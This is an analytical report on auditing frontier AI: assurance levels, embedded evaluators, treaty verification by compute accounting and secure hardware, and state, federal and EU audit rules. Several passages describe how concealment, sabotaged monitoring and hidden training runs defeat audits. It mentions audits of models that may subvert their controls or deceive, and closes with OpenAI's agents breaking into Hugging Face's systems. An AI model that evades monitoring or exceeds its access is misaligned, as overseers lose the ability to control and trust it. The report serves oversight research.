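| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Negligence; cherry-picked results; staff not following policy | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
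| Cannot detect | Undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware supply chains | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Rough price | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
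| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The main dividing line is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and negligence but are unlikely to find fraud. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they also aim to find deliberate deception.

Sampling explains much of the difference. If five of a company's 100 internal systems have a serious fault, an auditor who inspects 20 at random has about a 68% chance of finding at least one. This works when the faults come from carelessness, because nobody has tried to hide them from the auditor. But a dishonest company can leave the five systems off the list it gives the auditor, which reduces the chance to zero.

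Records have the same weakness. At AAL-2, an auditor who reads a sample of release decisions will probably notice that someone forgot to sign one, but the sample will look fine if managers backdated the signature and agreed on a story. An AAL-3 auditor sees major decisions as they happen and has continuous access to internal messages about safety, so the managers would have to keep up the deception while the auditor watched.

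AAL-3 still requires the auditors to trust that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. At AAL-4, separate teams therefore attack the verification system.

The rules on independence also get stricter. AAL-1 requires little more than the usual disclosure of conflicts of interest. At AAL-3, someone other than the company has to pay for the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it and receives the unredacted reports.

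Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, perhaps those that have come within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They don't say who should have AAL-3 or AAL-4. For a narrow question, a low level may be enough. The researcher with secret biology questions could run them in an AAL-1 audit with the filters off, though the result would be little evidence about the company's other models.

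### What the prices cover

Brundage and colleagues estimate these prices "with very high uncertainty", and nobody has yet bought an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit to check them against. The AAL-4 figure looks low, because three independent teams of ten people, at $300,000 a person, would cost $9 million a year, not including the cost of monitoring equipment or destroyed chips.

The lower levels also cost more than they seem to, because their conclusions go out of date quickly. A company that released a major model every two months and bought an AAL-1 audit each time would spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year. That approaches the price of AAL-3, and the audits still wouldn't reveal a hidden model.

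Neither sum is large for a leading developer, though the expense would matter more to small developers. The supply of people who can do the work may be a tighter limit than money.

### Readiness by December 2026

AAL-1 was achievable in January, and evaluators had run early pilots. The estimate for AAL-2 was early to mid-2026, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. That date seems to have slipped. For example, METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section drew on one confidential document instead of months of direct evidence.

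The projects that might reach AAL-2 began in the autumn. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* urged developers to start hosting evaluators inside their companies. It recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. The evaluators would cover at least the monitoring, permissions and security controls of AI agents inside the company, and the alignment of the models. Anthropic gave its METR team employee-like access in October.

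OpenAI followed in November with a more limited programme. It signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the projects show how much the terms can vary:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
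| Stages covered | Training, evaluation and internal use | Tests during post-training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with "scoped rules of access". OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what Apollo couldn't see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project closer to AAL-1 in length, although its staff work on site.

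Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

Apollo's project is as long as an AAL-2 audit but covers only one kind of risk, not the whole company. METR's position at Anthropic is probably the closest to AAL-2 so far. AAL-3 requires that outsiders have the authority to examine anything they choose. Neither developer has granted this, so early 2027 looks too optimistic for AAL-3.

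AVERI mostly leaves auditing to others. Brundage calls it an action-oriented think tank in *The Launch of AVERI*, but mentions plans for some pilot audits. Its best-known test so far is the double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model with Google DeepMind in August. This wasn't an audit of Google, but it was real progress on one of the tools for the higher assurance levels, because in January Brundage and colleagues could cite only enclave trials with small models that weren't in production.

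Other tools for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are still mostly research topics. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs, physical sensors, formal verification and recomputation (repeating part of a job to check its result). Proof of a full training run, which would help most to rule out secret training, is not yet feasible for the largest models.

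### When each side expects the other to cheat

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" because it might one day have to support an agreement between the United States and China. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (July 2025), examines which agreements rival states could check. Brundage co-wrote both works, so they aren't fully independent.

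Harack and colleagues compare an agreement to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both states do better if they comply than if both cheat, but each does best by cheating while the other complies. In a simple version, a state gets $c$ a year while both comply, $t$ a year while it cheats undetected, and $p$ a year after the agreement collapses. It values next year's payoff at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's. Complying is the better choice if the yearly chance $q$ of catching a cheat satisfies

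$$q \ge \frac{(1-\delta)(t-c)}{\delta(c-p)}.$$

With $t=5$, $c=3$, $p=1$ and $\delta=0.9$, an 11% chance of detection each year is enough to deter cheating. If cheating is worth 23 instead of 5, the formula gives 1.11, and no annual inspection can deter it, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the states can check and respond every month, a detection chance of about 9% a month is enough to deter even this larger gain. But the model assumes that the cheat's advantage ends when the other side finds out, and a state that had secretly built a decisive weapon might keep its advantage after being discovered.

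The history of arms control fits this picture fairly well. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades working out how to verify compliance. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Harack and colleagues expect states to want much more certainty about AI if they think it could decide the balance of power.

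They make four pessimistic assumptions, so that their proposals should also work in easier conditions:

1. Developers can spread the training of a large model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors can't watch only the biggest sites.
2. Algorithms may improve quickly, which would make any given quantity of computing power more dangerous.
3. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
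4. Treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

The table gives their verdicts on six example agreements.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
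| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

Existing hardware is therefore enough for agreements to share or pool things, but these wouldn't stop a rival from training a dangerous model. An agreement to prevent such training comes under the fifth row. The five years would end in mid-2030 if the serious effort started as soon as the report was published. Weapons are harder to verify because they move around and no army wants a rival to inspect how they work.

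### Hidden data centres and hidden training runs

Completeness matters more here than in any audit of a willing company. A state that intends to cheat won't tamper with the model it shows to inspectors if it can train another in a building they don't know about. Finding undeclared data centres is harder for inspectors than checking the declared ones.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists what states would need to know: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Compute accounting deals with the first two. Its arithmetic is simple. If $K$ is the time available on all known chips, $V$ the time that inspectors have matched to permitted work, and $S$ the time available on secret chips, then the hidden work $H$ can be no larger than

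$$H \le (K-V)+S.$$

If a state has 100,000 known chips and inspectors can account for 98% of the chips' time over a year, the other 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all year, or 24,000 running for a month. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given model every year, then after three years those 2,000 chips could do what once took 16,000. Inspectors would have to keep reducing the unaccounted share to maintain the same level of assurance.

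A cheat could also hide a large run inside $V$ by splitting it into small jobs that each look harmless. Harack and colleagues think random checks would catch a major attempt. If the cheat splits a run into 1,000 jobs and inspectors examine 1% of all small jobs, the chance that they miss every piece is about one in 23,000 ($0.99^{1000}$). The checks work only if inspectors can recognise a fragment of a forbidden run, which may be difficult when many permitted jobs look similar.

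Secret chips are the hardest part of verification, because no record from a known data centre can reveal them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need a suspected state's permission, methods that depend on rules for advanced hardware, and "national technical means", which need little or no access. National technical means include satellite images and other intelligence. They can reveal large investments in chips or power but not what the chips compute.

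They may also miss small sites. If each chip with its cooling draws 1.5 kilowatts, 2,000 chips need three megawatts, which might not stand out in an industrial area. The cost of making chips helps a little, because a state can't use the money and engineers it has put into known production for a secret factory. Other states can therefore estimate roughly how much that state might be hiding.

Some violations leave almost no trace for compute accounting to detect. Brundage and colleagues mention disabling a safety feature and carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because stealing uranium reduces the remaining stock, while copying weights leaves the originals in place. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what AI inspectors could borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which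 checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons. The agency's methods for tracking physical objects should be easier to apply to chips than to models.

An auditor of one company can use chip suppliers' sales records and cloud providers' bills, and a whistleblower can go to the government. A state hiding a project may control all of these, so Harack and colleagues rely mainly on hardware and treat interviews and other methods that depend on people as a supplement.

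### What states would have to build

Harack and colleagues propose two technical schemes that share most of their steps.

1. Hardware in a state's data centres produces commitments to the code, data and models in use. The commitments go to the rival state, but the contents stay secret.
2. The state later sends the contents, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together, and a program there checks them against the commitments.
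3. The rival sends in its own secret tests. Programs that both sides have reviewed check whether the work followed the rules, and only the results come out.

The programs in the neutral data centre could also check how a state trained a model. The state would supply a full record of the training, and the programs would repeat parts of it to test whether they led to the declared weights. This method still needs research because small numerical differences between chips make it difficult to repeat training exactly.

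In the first scheme, enclaves in existing AI chips produce the commitments. States could introduce it quickly, but physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's enclaves showed that such hardware may not withstand an attacker who has the machine, and here the machine is held by the state under suspicion. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that both sides inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

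A state may also not trust enclaves designed by a company in its rival's territory, and nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues suggest destroying samples, which works best when tampering is widespread. If someone has altered only ten chips out of 100,000, destroying 300 at random has about a 3% chance of finding one.

The second scheme avoids much of this by adding new devices to the network equipment that produce commitments to all the traffic between machines. These devices don't need the most advanced chips, so the two states could make them together in an older factory, each watching the other. Harack and colleagues think states might design and install them with as little as several months of focused work, but acknowledge many open questions about cost and difficulty at scale. New security features inside AI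 chips would take years to design and spread through the world's data centres. If the states ran both schemes, a cheat would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

Both schemes also need better methods for inspecting data centres and protection against hackers with a government's resources. States would have to check each other's secret tests, in case a supposed safety test is really a way to steal information.

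### Cost, secrecy and feasibility

Verification between states costs much more than inspectors' pay, because states would also have to fit equipment in many data centres, build a neutral one and perhaps accept slower computing. They could save money by exempting less powerful chips, but some AI work would then go unchecked. They could also limit how anyone may arrange chips, which requires little sensitive information. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that such limits could make a forbidden run about 100 times as expensive. But the limits would also hinder lawful projects, and they couldn't ban large models outright. The argument for paying more is that the alternative is an arms race, which could cost far more and raise the risk of war.

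Secrecy is a more serious objection, because inspectors who count a state's chips also learn where they are, which could help an enemy attack the sites. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that they would expose the apparatus protecting his regime. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing such secrets. For military chips, the Oxford report suggests research into containerised data centres, which inspectors would check and seal before the army moved them to an undisclosed place.

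This might protect the location of declared chips, but it would make undeclared ones harder to find. Inspectors who saw an unfamiliar container of chips would need a way to tell whether they had sealed it, and the state might refuse to let them look. The neutral data centre has a milder version of the same conflict, because each extra detail in its results makes cheating easier to detect but also reveals more to the rival.

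Many people also doubt that auditors can keep up with AI development. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure evaluators' new access to companies produces useful results. Even perfect compute accounting would show an auditor only that a company trained a particular model, not whether the model is safe.

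Brundage and colleagues answer the first concern by checking each thing about as often as it changes. Auditors might review a company's safety culture once or twice a year, examine a training run when it happens, and monitor the product continuously with automated tools. This would keep the facts up to date, but auditors still couldn't test reliably for deception if nobody has invented a way to do it. States may therefore be able to verify simple physical limits, such as how much computing power a rival uses for training, before they can verify that the rival's models are safe.

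Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. On a pessimistic reading of the history Harack and colleagues review, states have never accepted significant limits on an important military technology that had no substitute. They reply that an AI agreement has many adjustable parts, including which chips it covers, where the neutral data centre stands and how soon after a training run checks take place, so negotiators have more room to find terms both sides can accept. They also estimate that serious work on the equipment must begin at least a year, and perhaps several years, before full verification can start. States that wait for a crisis before building it would have to negotiate without being able to check each other's promises.

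## Audit rules in Illinois, California and the White House accord

A legislature can order a company to accept inspectors, a power that rival countries don't have over each other. Illinois used that power in July 2026. In September, California passed two laws that prepare for audits without requiring any, and six companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors. The state laws settle who may audit, what the auditor may see and who gets the report. Neither state requires secure enclaves or cryptographic proofs, so developers and their auditors still choose the technical design.

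The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Each of the new rules is open to at least one of these criticisms.

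### Illinois requires a yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

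A company qualifies if it trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning, and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The first condition may exclude more capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 2026 would take $0.75 \times 10^{26}$ in 2028, and the act would no longer cover it.

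The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, which requires the developer to publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. Because the developer writes the framework, much of the audit involves checking whether it kept its own promises. If a framework promises a biology test before each release but sets too lenient a pass mark, the auditor can establish whether the test took place and what the score was. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge the pass mark.

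The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The auditor may therefore have to compare what a developer published with what the developer knew, as METR did with Anthropic's public and private estimates of research speed.

A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evades control. This definition suits the researcher with secret biology questions fairly well. It leaves out discrimination in hiring and the effects of recommendation algorithms on users' mental health, which are probably closer to the everyday harms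 that the center worries about.

The act gives auditors stronger access than any voluntary arrangement. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. An Illinois developer that withheld a necessary document would be breaking the law, whereas Dailymotion and LinkedIn could refuse any question. But the developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove materials, restrict note-taking, and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The result is on-site access under contract, much like the arrangements METR has had with Anthropic, except that the developer can't simply cancel it.

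The act is less clear about testing. It refers to "materials" and never mentions running the model or attacking the systems that monitor it. An auditor could argue that such tests are necessary to assess the developer's internal controls, which the report must cover in detail. But a cautious auditor could probably meet the requirements by reading documents alone, which is less technical testing than Brundage and colleagues expect even at AAL-1, their lowest level.

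The auditor's report must also describe any material departures from the act, the methods used, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, and conflicts of interest. The report names everyone involved, and the lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

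The developer redacts the report and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Even when state officials request the report, they are entitled under the act only to a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. At AAL-3, by contrast, an oversight body routinely receives the full report.

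A developer that misses an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save as much as it lost in fines. If each missed audit counts as one violation, missing three in a row could bring $7 million in fines, more than twice the $3 million minimum price of three such audits. Neither sum would matter much to a company with billions in revenue, so the act probably relies more on developers' reluctance to break the law openly.

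The act also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general. This protection may do more than the audit to reveal undeclared models, because employees may know about them, while the act doesn't require the auditor to search for them or account for the company's chips.

### California starts with the auditors

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but as Cotra pointed out, AI auditors mostly don't yet. California's SB 813 is meant to fill this gap.

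The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider applicants' technical expertise, how they measure risk, their conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an organization for reasons such as misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity. Working groups will advise on standards, and their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

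SB 813 states that it doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. Developers' one incentive is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A careful company could use the audit to show that it took reasonable precautions, but a careless one could look for the most lenient approved auditor and show the court a clean report. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns about this kind of protection for companies.

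AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct. According to CalMatters' summary, *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, a researcher testing a chatbot through an ordinary account wouldn't need to register.

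Registered auditors can't have financial, business or employment ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules if they meet certain conditions. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to work for the company can apply as soon as the audit ends, and may be lenient during the audit as a result.

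Illinois's first audits can begin on the day California's criteria are due, and a year before its registry has to open. Developers will therefore have to choose their first Illinois auditors with little official guidance on who is competent. Virginia is further behind. It has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI models* by the Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills.

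### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general because President Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external "auditor or evaluator" checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the problems get fixed.

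With many outside reviews, nobody inside the company has to act on the findings. The second and fourth layers would help with this weakness, but the accord sends the auditor's findings to the board, not to the public or a regulator, and creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

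The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team; engage an outside auditor; say how and when it will introduce technical safeguards |
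| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the safeguards; try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is complying |

The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the audit itself has no deadline. A company could comply by signing a contract on December 31 for a three-year audit. The auditor could also start a month before the company has settled the standards that the audit is supposed to test. This would be useful if the auditor could point out gaps early, but it would also make the auditor partly responsible for the controls it later has to judge.

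In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, which the article discloses. The criticism is still correct, because a developer could keep the promise to hire an external auditor with either a two-week test by a firm that designed the controls or a six-month investigation by an embedded team.

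The accord's wording may even favour less independent auditors. Anthropic can't "hire" METR in the ordinary sense, because METR doesn't take its money. A consulting firm that Anthropic pays fits the word better. The White House would probably accept an unpaid evaluator if a company proposed one, since the accord refers to an "auditor or evaluator", but nobody is required to check.

Congress could turn these promises into legal requirements. On 15 September, OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require independent audits of the largest AI companies' models. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. The bill was then pending, and two weeks later the accord still said that legislation might eventually make sense.

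A federal law could also change how developers comply in Illinois. The state act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's, along with equivalent incident reporting. The accord almost certainly doesn't qualify, because it imposes no requirements. A law based on the FRONTIER Act might, depending on its final terms.

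### Outside evaluation under the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers more models than the Illinois law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of Illinois's threshold. The provider must evaluate such a model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, but may use its own staff.

The commitment to use outsiders comes from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to testing them in-house. They can skip the external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and find no one suitable. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives a reluctant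 company a reason not to search hard.

The code is more specific about technical access than the American rules. After release, signatories are supposed to give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's replies without permission. This promise would help the researcher whose biology questions are secret, but the researcher can't verify that it is kept.

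Companies don't have to sign the code, and Meta declined to in 2025. However, the act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. Under the act's timetable, the Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for refusing access, much more than for skipping an audit in Illinois.

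| | Illinois | California | White House accord | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must a developer have an outside audit? | Yes, every year | No | It has promised to | Signatories of the code have promised to, with exceptions |
| Main subject | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whether internal controls work | Systemic risks of a model |
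| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the AI Office can appoint its own experts |
| Who receives the report? | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | The audited company | A board committee | The AI Office |

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and both Illinois and California forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. These rules stop the crudest kind of bribery, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire another auditor the next year. Suppose an annual audit costs $1 million and the auditor expects to keep a satisfied client for five years. A harsh first report then puts $4 million of future income at risk, even though no payment depends on an audit's result.

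The Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps auditors honest, because a single fraud can destroy a firm. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But the example also weakens the argument, since Andersen had a strong reputation to lose and approved the books anyway. Reputation also works only if people eventually find out that a report was wrong. Enron's bankruptcy exposed its accounts, but a lenient AI audit published with most of the evidence redacted might never be discovered.

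The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The researchers worked with the state's regulator and randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system. The others continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

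The new system changed several things together:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no control over the money.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements, which Duflo and colleagues call back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

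Under the old system, the auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Out of every 100 plants, the auditors passed 93, and if all the violations they reported were real, only 41 of those 93 complied. A plant with a clean report therefore had about a 44% chance of complying, compared with 41% for a plant picked at random, so the regulator learned almost nothing from audits that cost money every year.

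Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If that reduction applied equally to the particulate readings, about 10 of the 52 false passes would remain, and a clean report would be right about 80% of the time. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, which more honest audits alone would not have guaranteed.

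The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because auditors in the new system got most of them at once. Random assignment might have achieved little without the back-checks, so a government that copied only the cheapest part couldn't tell from this experiment whether it would work.

Central payment should carry over to AI most easily, because it doesn't depend on what the auditor measures and it removes the same incentive. Anthropic already favours something like it in the long run, and AAL-3 requires it. Illinois's act already charges large developers a share of the state's costs of running the law. The legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge and have the state pay the auditors, without raising the total cost of the audits.

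Random assignment is harder with so few companies and auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and an established audit industry, whereas only six companies signed the accord, and probably very few groups can assess whether a frontier model might sabotage its monitoring. Some of these groups already work for one developer and might have to avoid auditing its rivals. If only two suitable auditors remain for a company, a random draw gives the one it prefers a 50% chance every year. A public body could instead choose the auditor, as the EU's AI Office can when it appoints experts. This would still take the choice away from the developer, but the body would need enough expertise of its own to choose well.

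Whether a back-check works depends on the question the audit asks. A second inspector can hold a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading, and some AI tests can be repeated in the same way. If an auditor reports 200 test results and has altered a tenth of them to look better, a second team that reruns 20 at random has about an 88% chance ($1-0.9^{20}$) of finding at least one altered result, provided that the model is unchanged and the tests are repeatable. A commitment to the model's weights would help show that the model is unchanged, and an enclave could let the second team rerun the tests without seeing the weights.

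A judgement about a company's safety culture is harder to recheck. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Two honest auditors might therefore disagree about a model's risk, and a regulator that paid them for accuracy would have no correct answer to check their findings against. The regulator could still have a second team review the same evidence and publish where the two disagreed. In Illinois, the second team would also need access to the developer's records, but the act gives that access only to the auditor the developer hired.

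## How budget, trust and the question decide between the designs

Because the American rules leave the technical design open, developers and auditors have to choose one. The table compares the designs that someone has tried or worked out in detail. "Unknown" means there is no published figure.

| Design | What the owner must trust | What the auditor must trust | Questions it allows | Known cost or time | What it guarantees | Largest real use |
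| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests through a public interface | Nobody beyond its ordinary customers | The provider, to serve everyone the model it names | How the finished product behaves | Under $1 to check which model an endpoint serves; staff time unknown | An upper limit on failures for the kind of prompt sampled | 31 endpoints at nine providers |
| Review under contract | The reviewers, to keep secrets | The owner, to supply genuine and complete records | Almost any, including questions about decisions and staff | One assessment took 11 weeks; cost unknown | An expert opinion | Pilot with four developers |
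| Remote questions about logs | Its own staff, who read the auditor's code | The owner, for both the data and the result | Totals and averages that the owner approves | $500,000 pledged to the whole project; cost per audit unknown | The records stay with the owner | About 70 million rows at LinkedIn |
| Shared enclave | The chip maker, the host and the approved software | The same, plus the owner's choice of model | Tests written in advance | 28 minutes in the 2024 trial; legal costs unknown | Neither side reads the other's secrets | One Gemini model on one H100 |
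| Attestable audit | The chip maker and the host | The same | Tests written in advance | About $1.10 to generate 500 short summaries; full audit unknown | Customers get the model that the auditor tested | None (prototype with 8 billion parameters) |
| Zero-knowledge audit | The cryptography | The cryptography, plus the owner's claim that the committed model is the real one | Fixed calculations on a committed model or dataset | About $10 of computing for 1,000 multiple-choice questions | The answer is correct for the committed model | None (prototype with 400 billion parameters) |
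| Verification between states | Equipment that both states build and guard | The same, plus its own intelligence about undeclared sites | What large computing sites trained or ran | At least a year of preparation; cost unknown | A limit on hidden computing | None |

The prices aren't directly comparable. The $10 for a zero-knowledge audit covers computing but not the people who write the test and interpret the score, while almost all the cost of a review under contract is paying such people. Only reviewers inside a company, or the unbuilt system for states, have much chance of finding something the owner hasn't declared.

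### An order for making the choice

OpenMined listed the owner's budget first among its three factors, then trust, then the type of question. Starting with the budget makes it easy to pick an affordable design and then ask whatever it can answer. The reverse order avoids this:

1. Fix the question, and decide which answers would change somebody's decision.
2. Identify the asset that holds the answer, and how much of it the auditor has to see.
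3. List what each party fears: a leak, a fake or an omission.
4. Choose the cheapest design that covers every fear on the list. If none does, narrow the question or tell readers which fear remains.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an investigation that had trouble at step 2. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. This was the only outside investigation, and the researchers couldn't query the main model involved. Without querying the model, it is hard to find out why it acted as it did, however well the researchers used their time.

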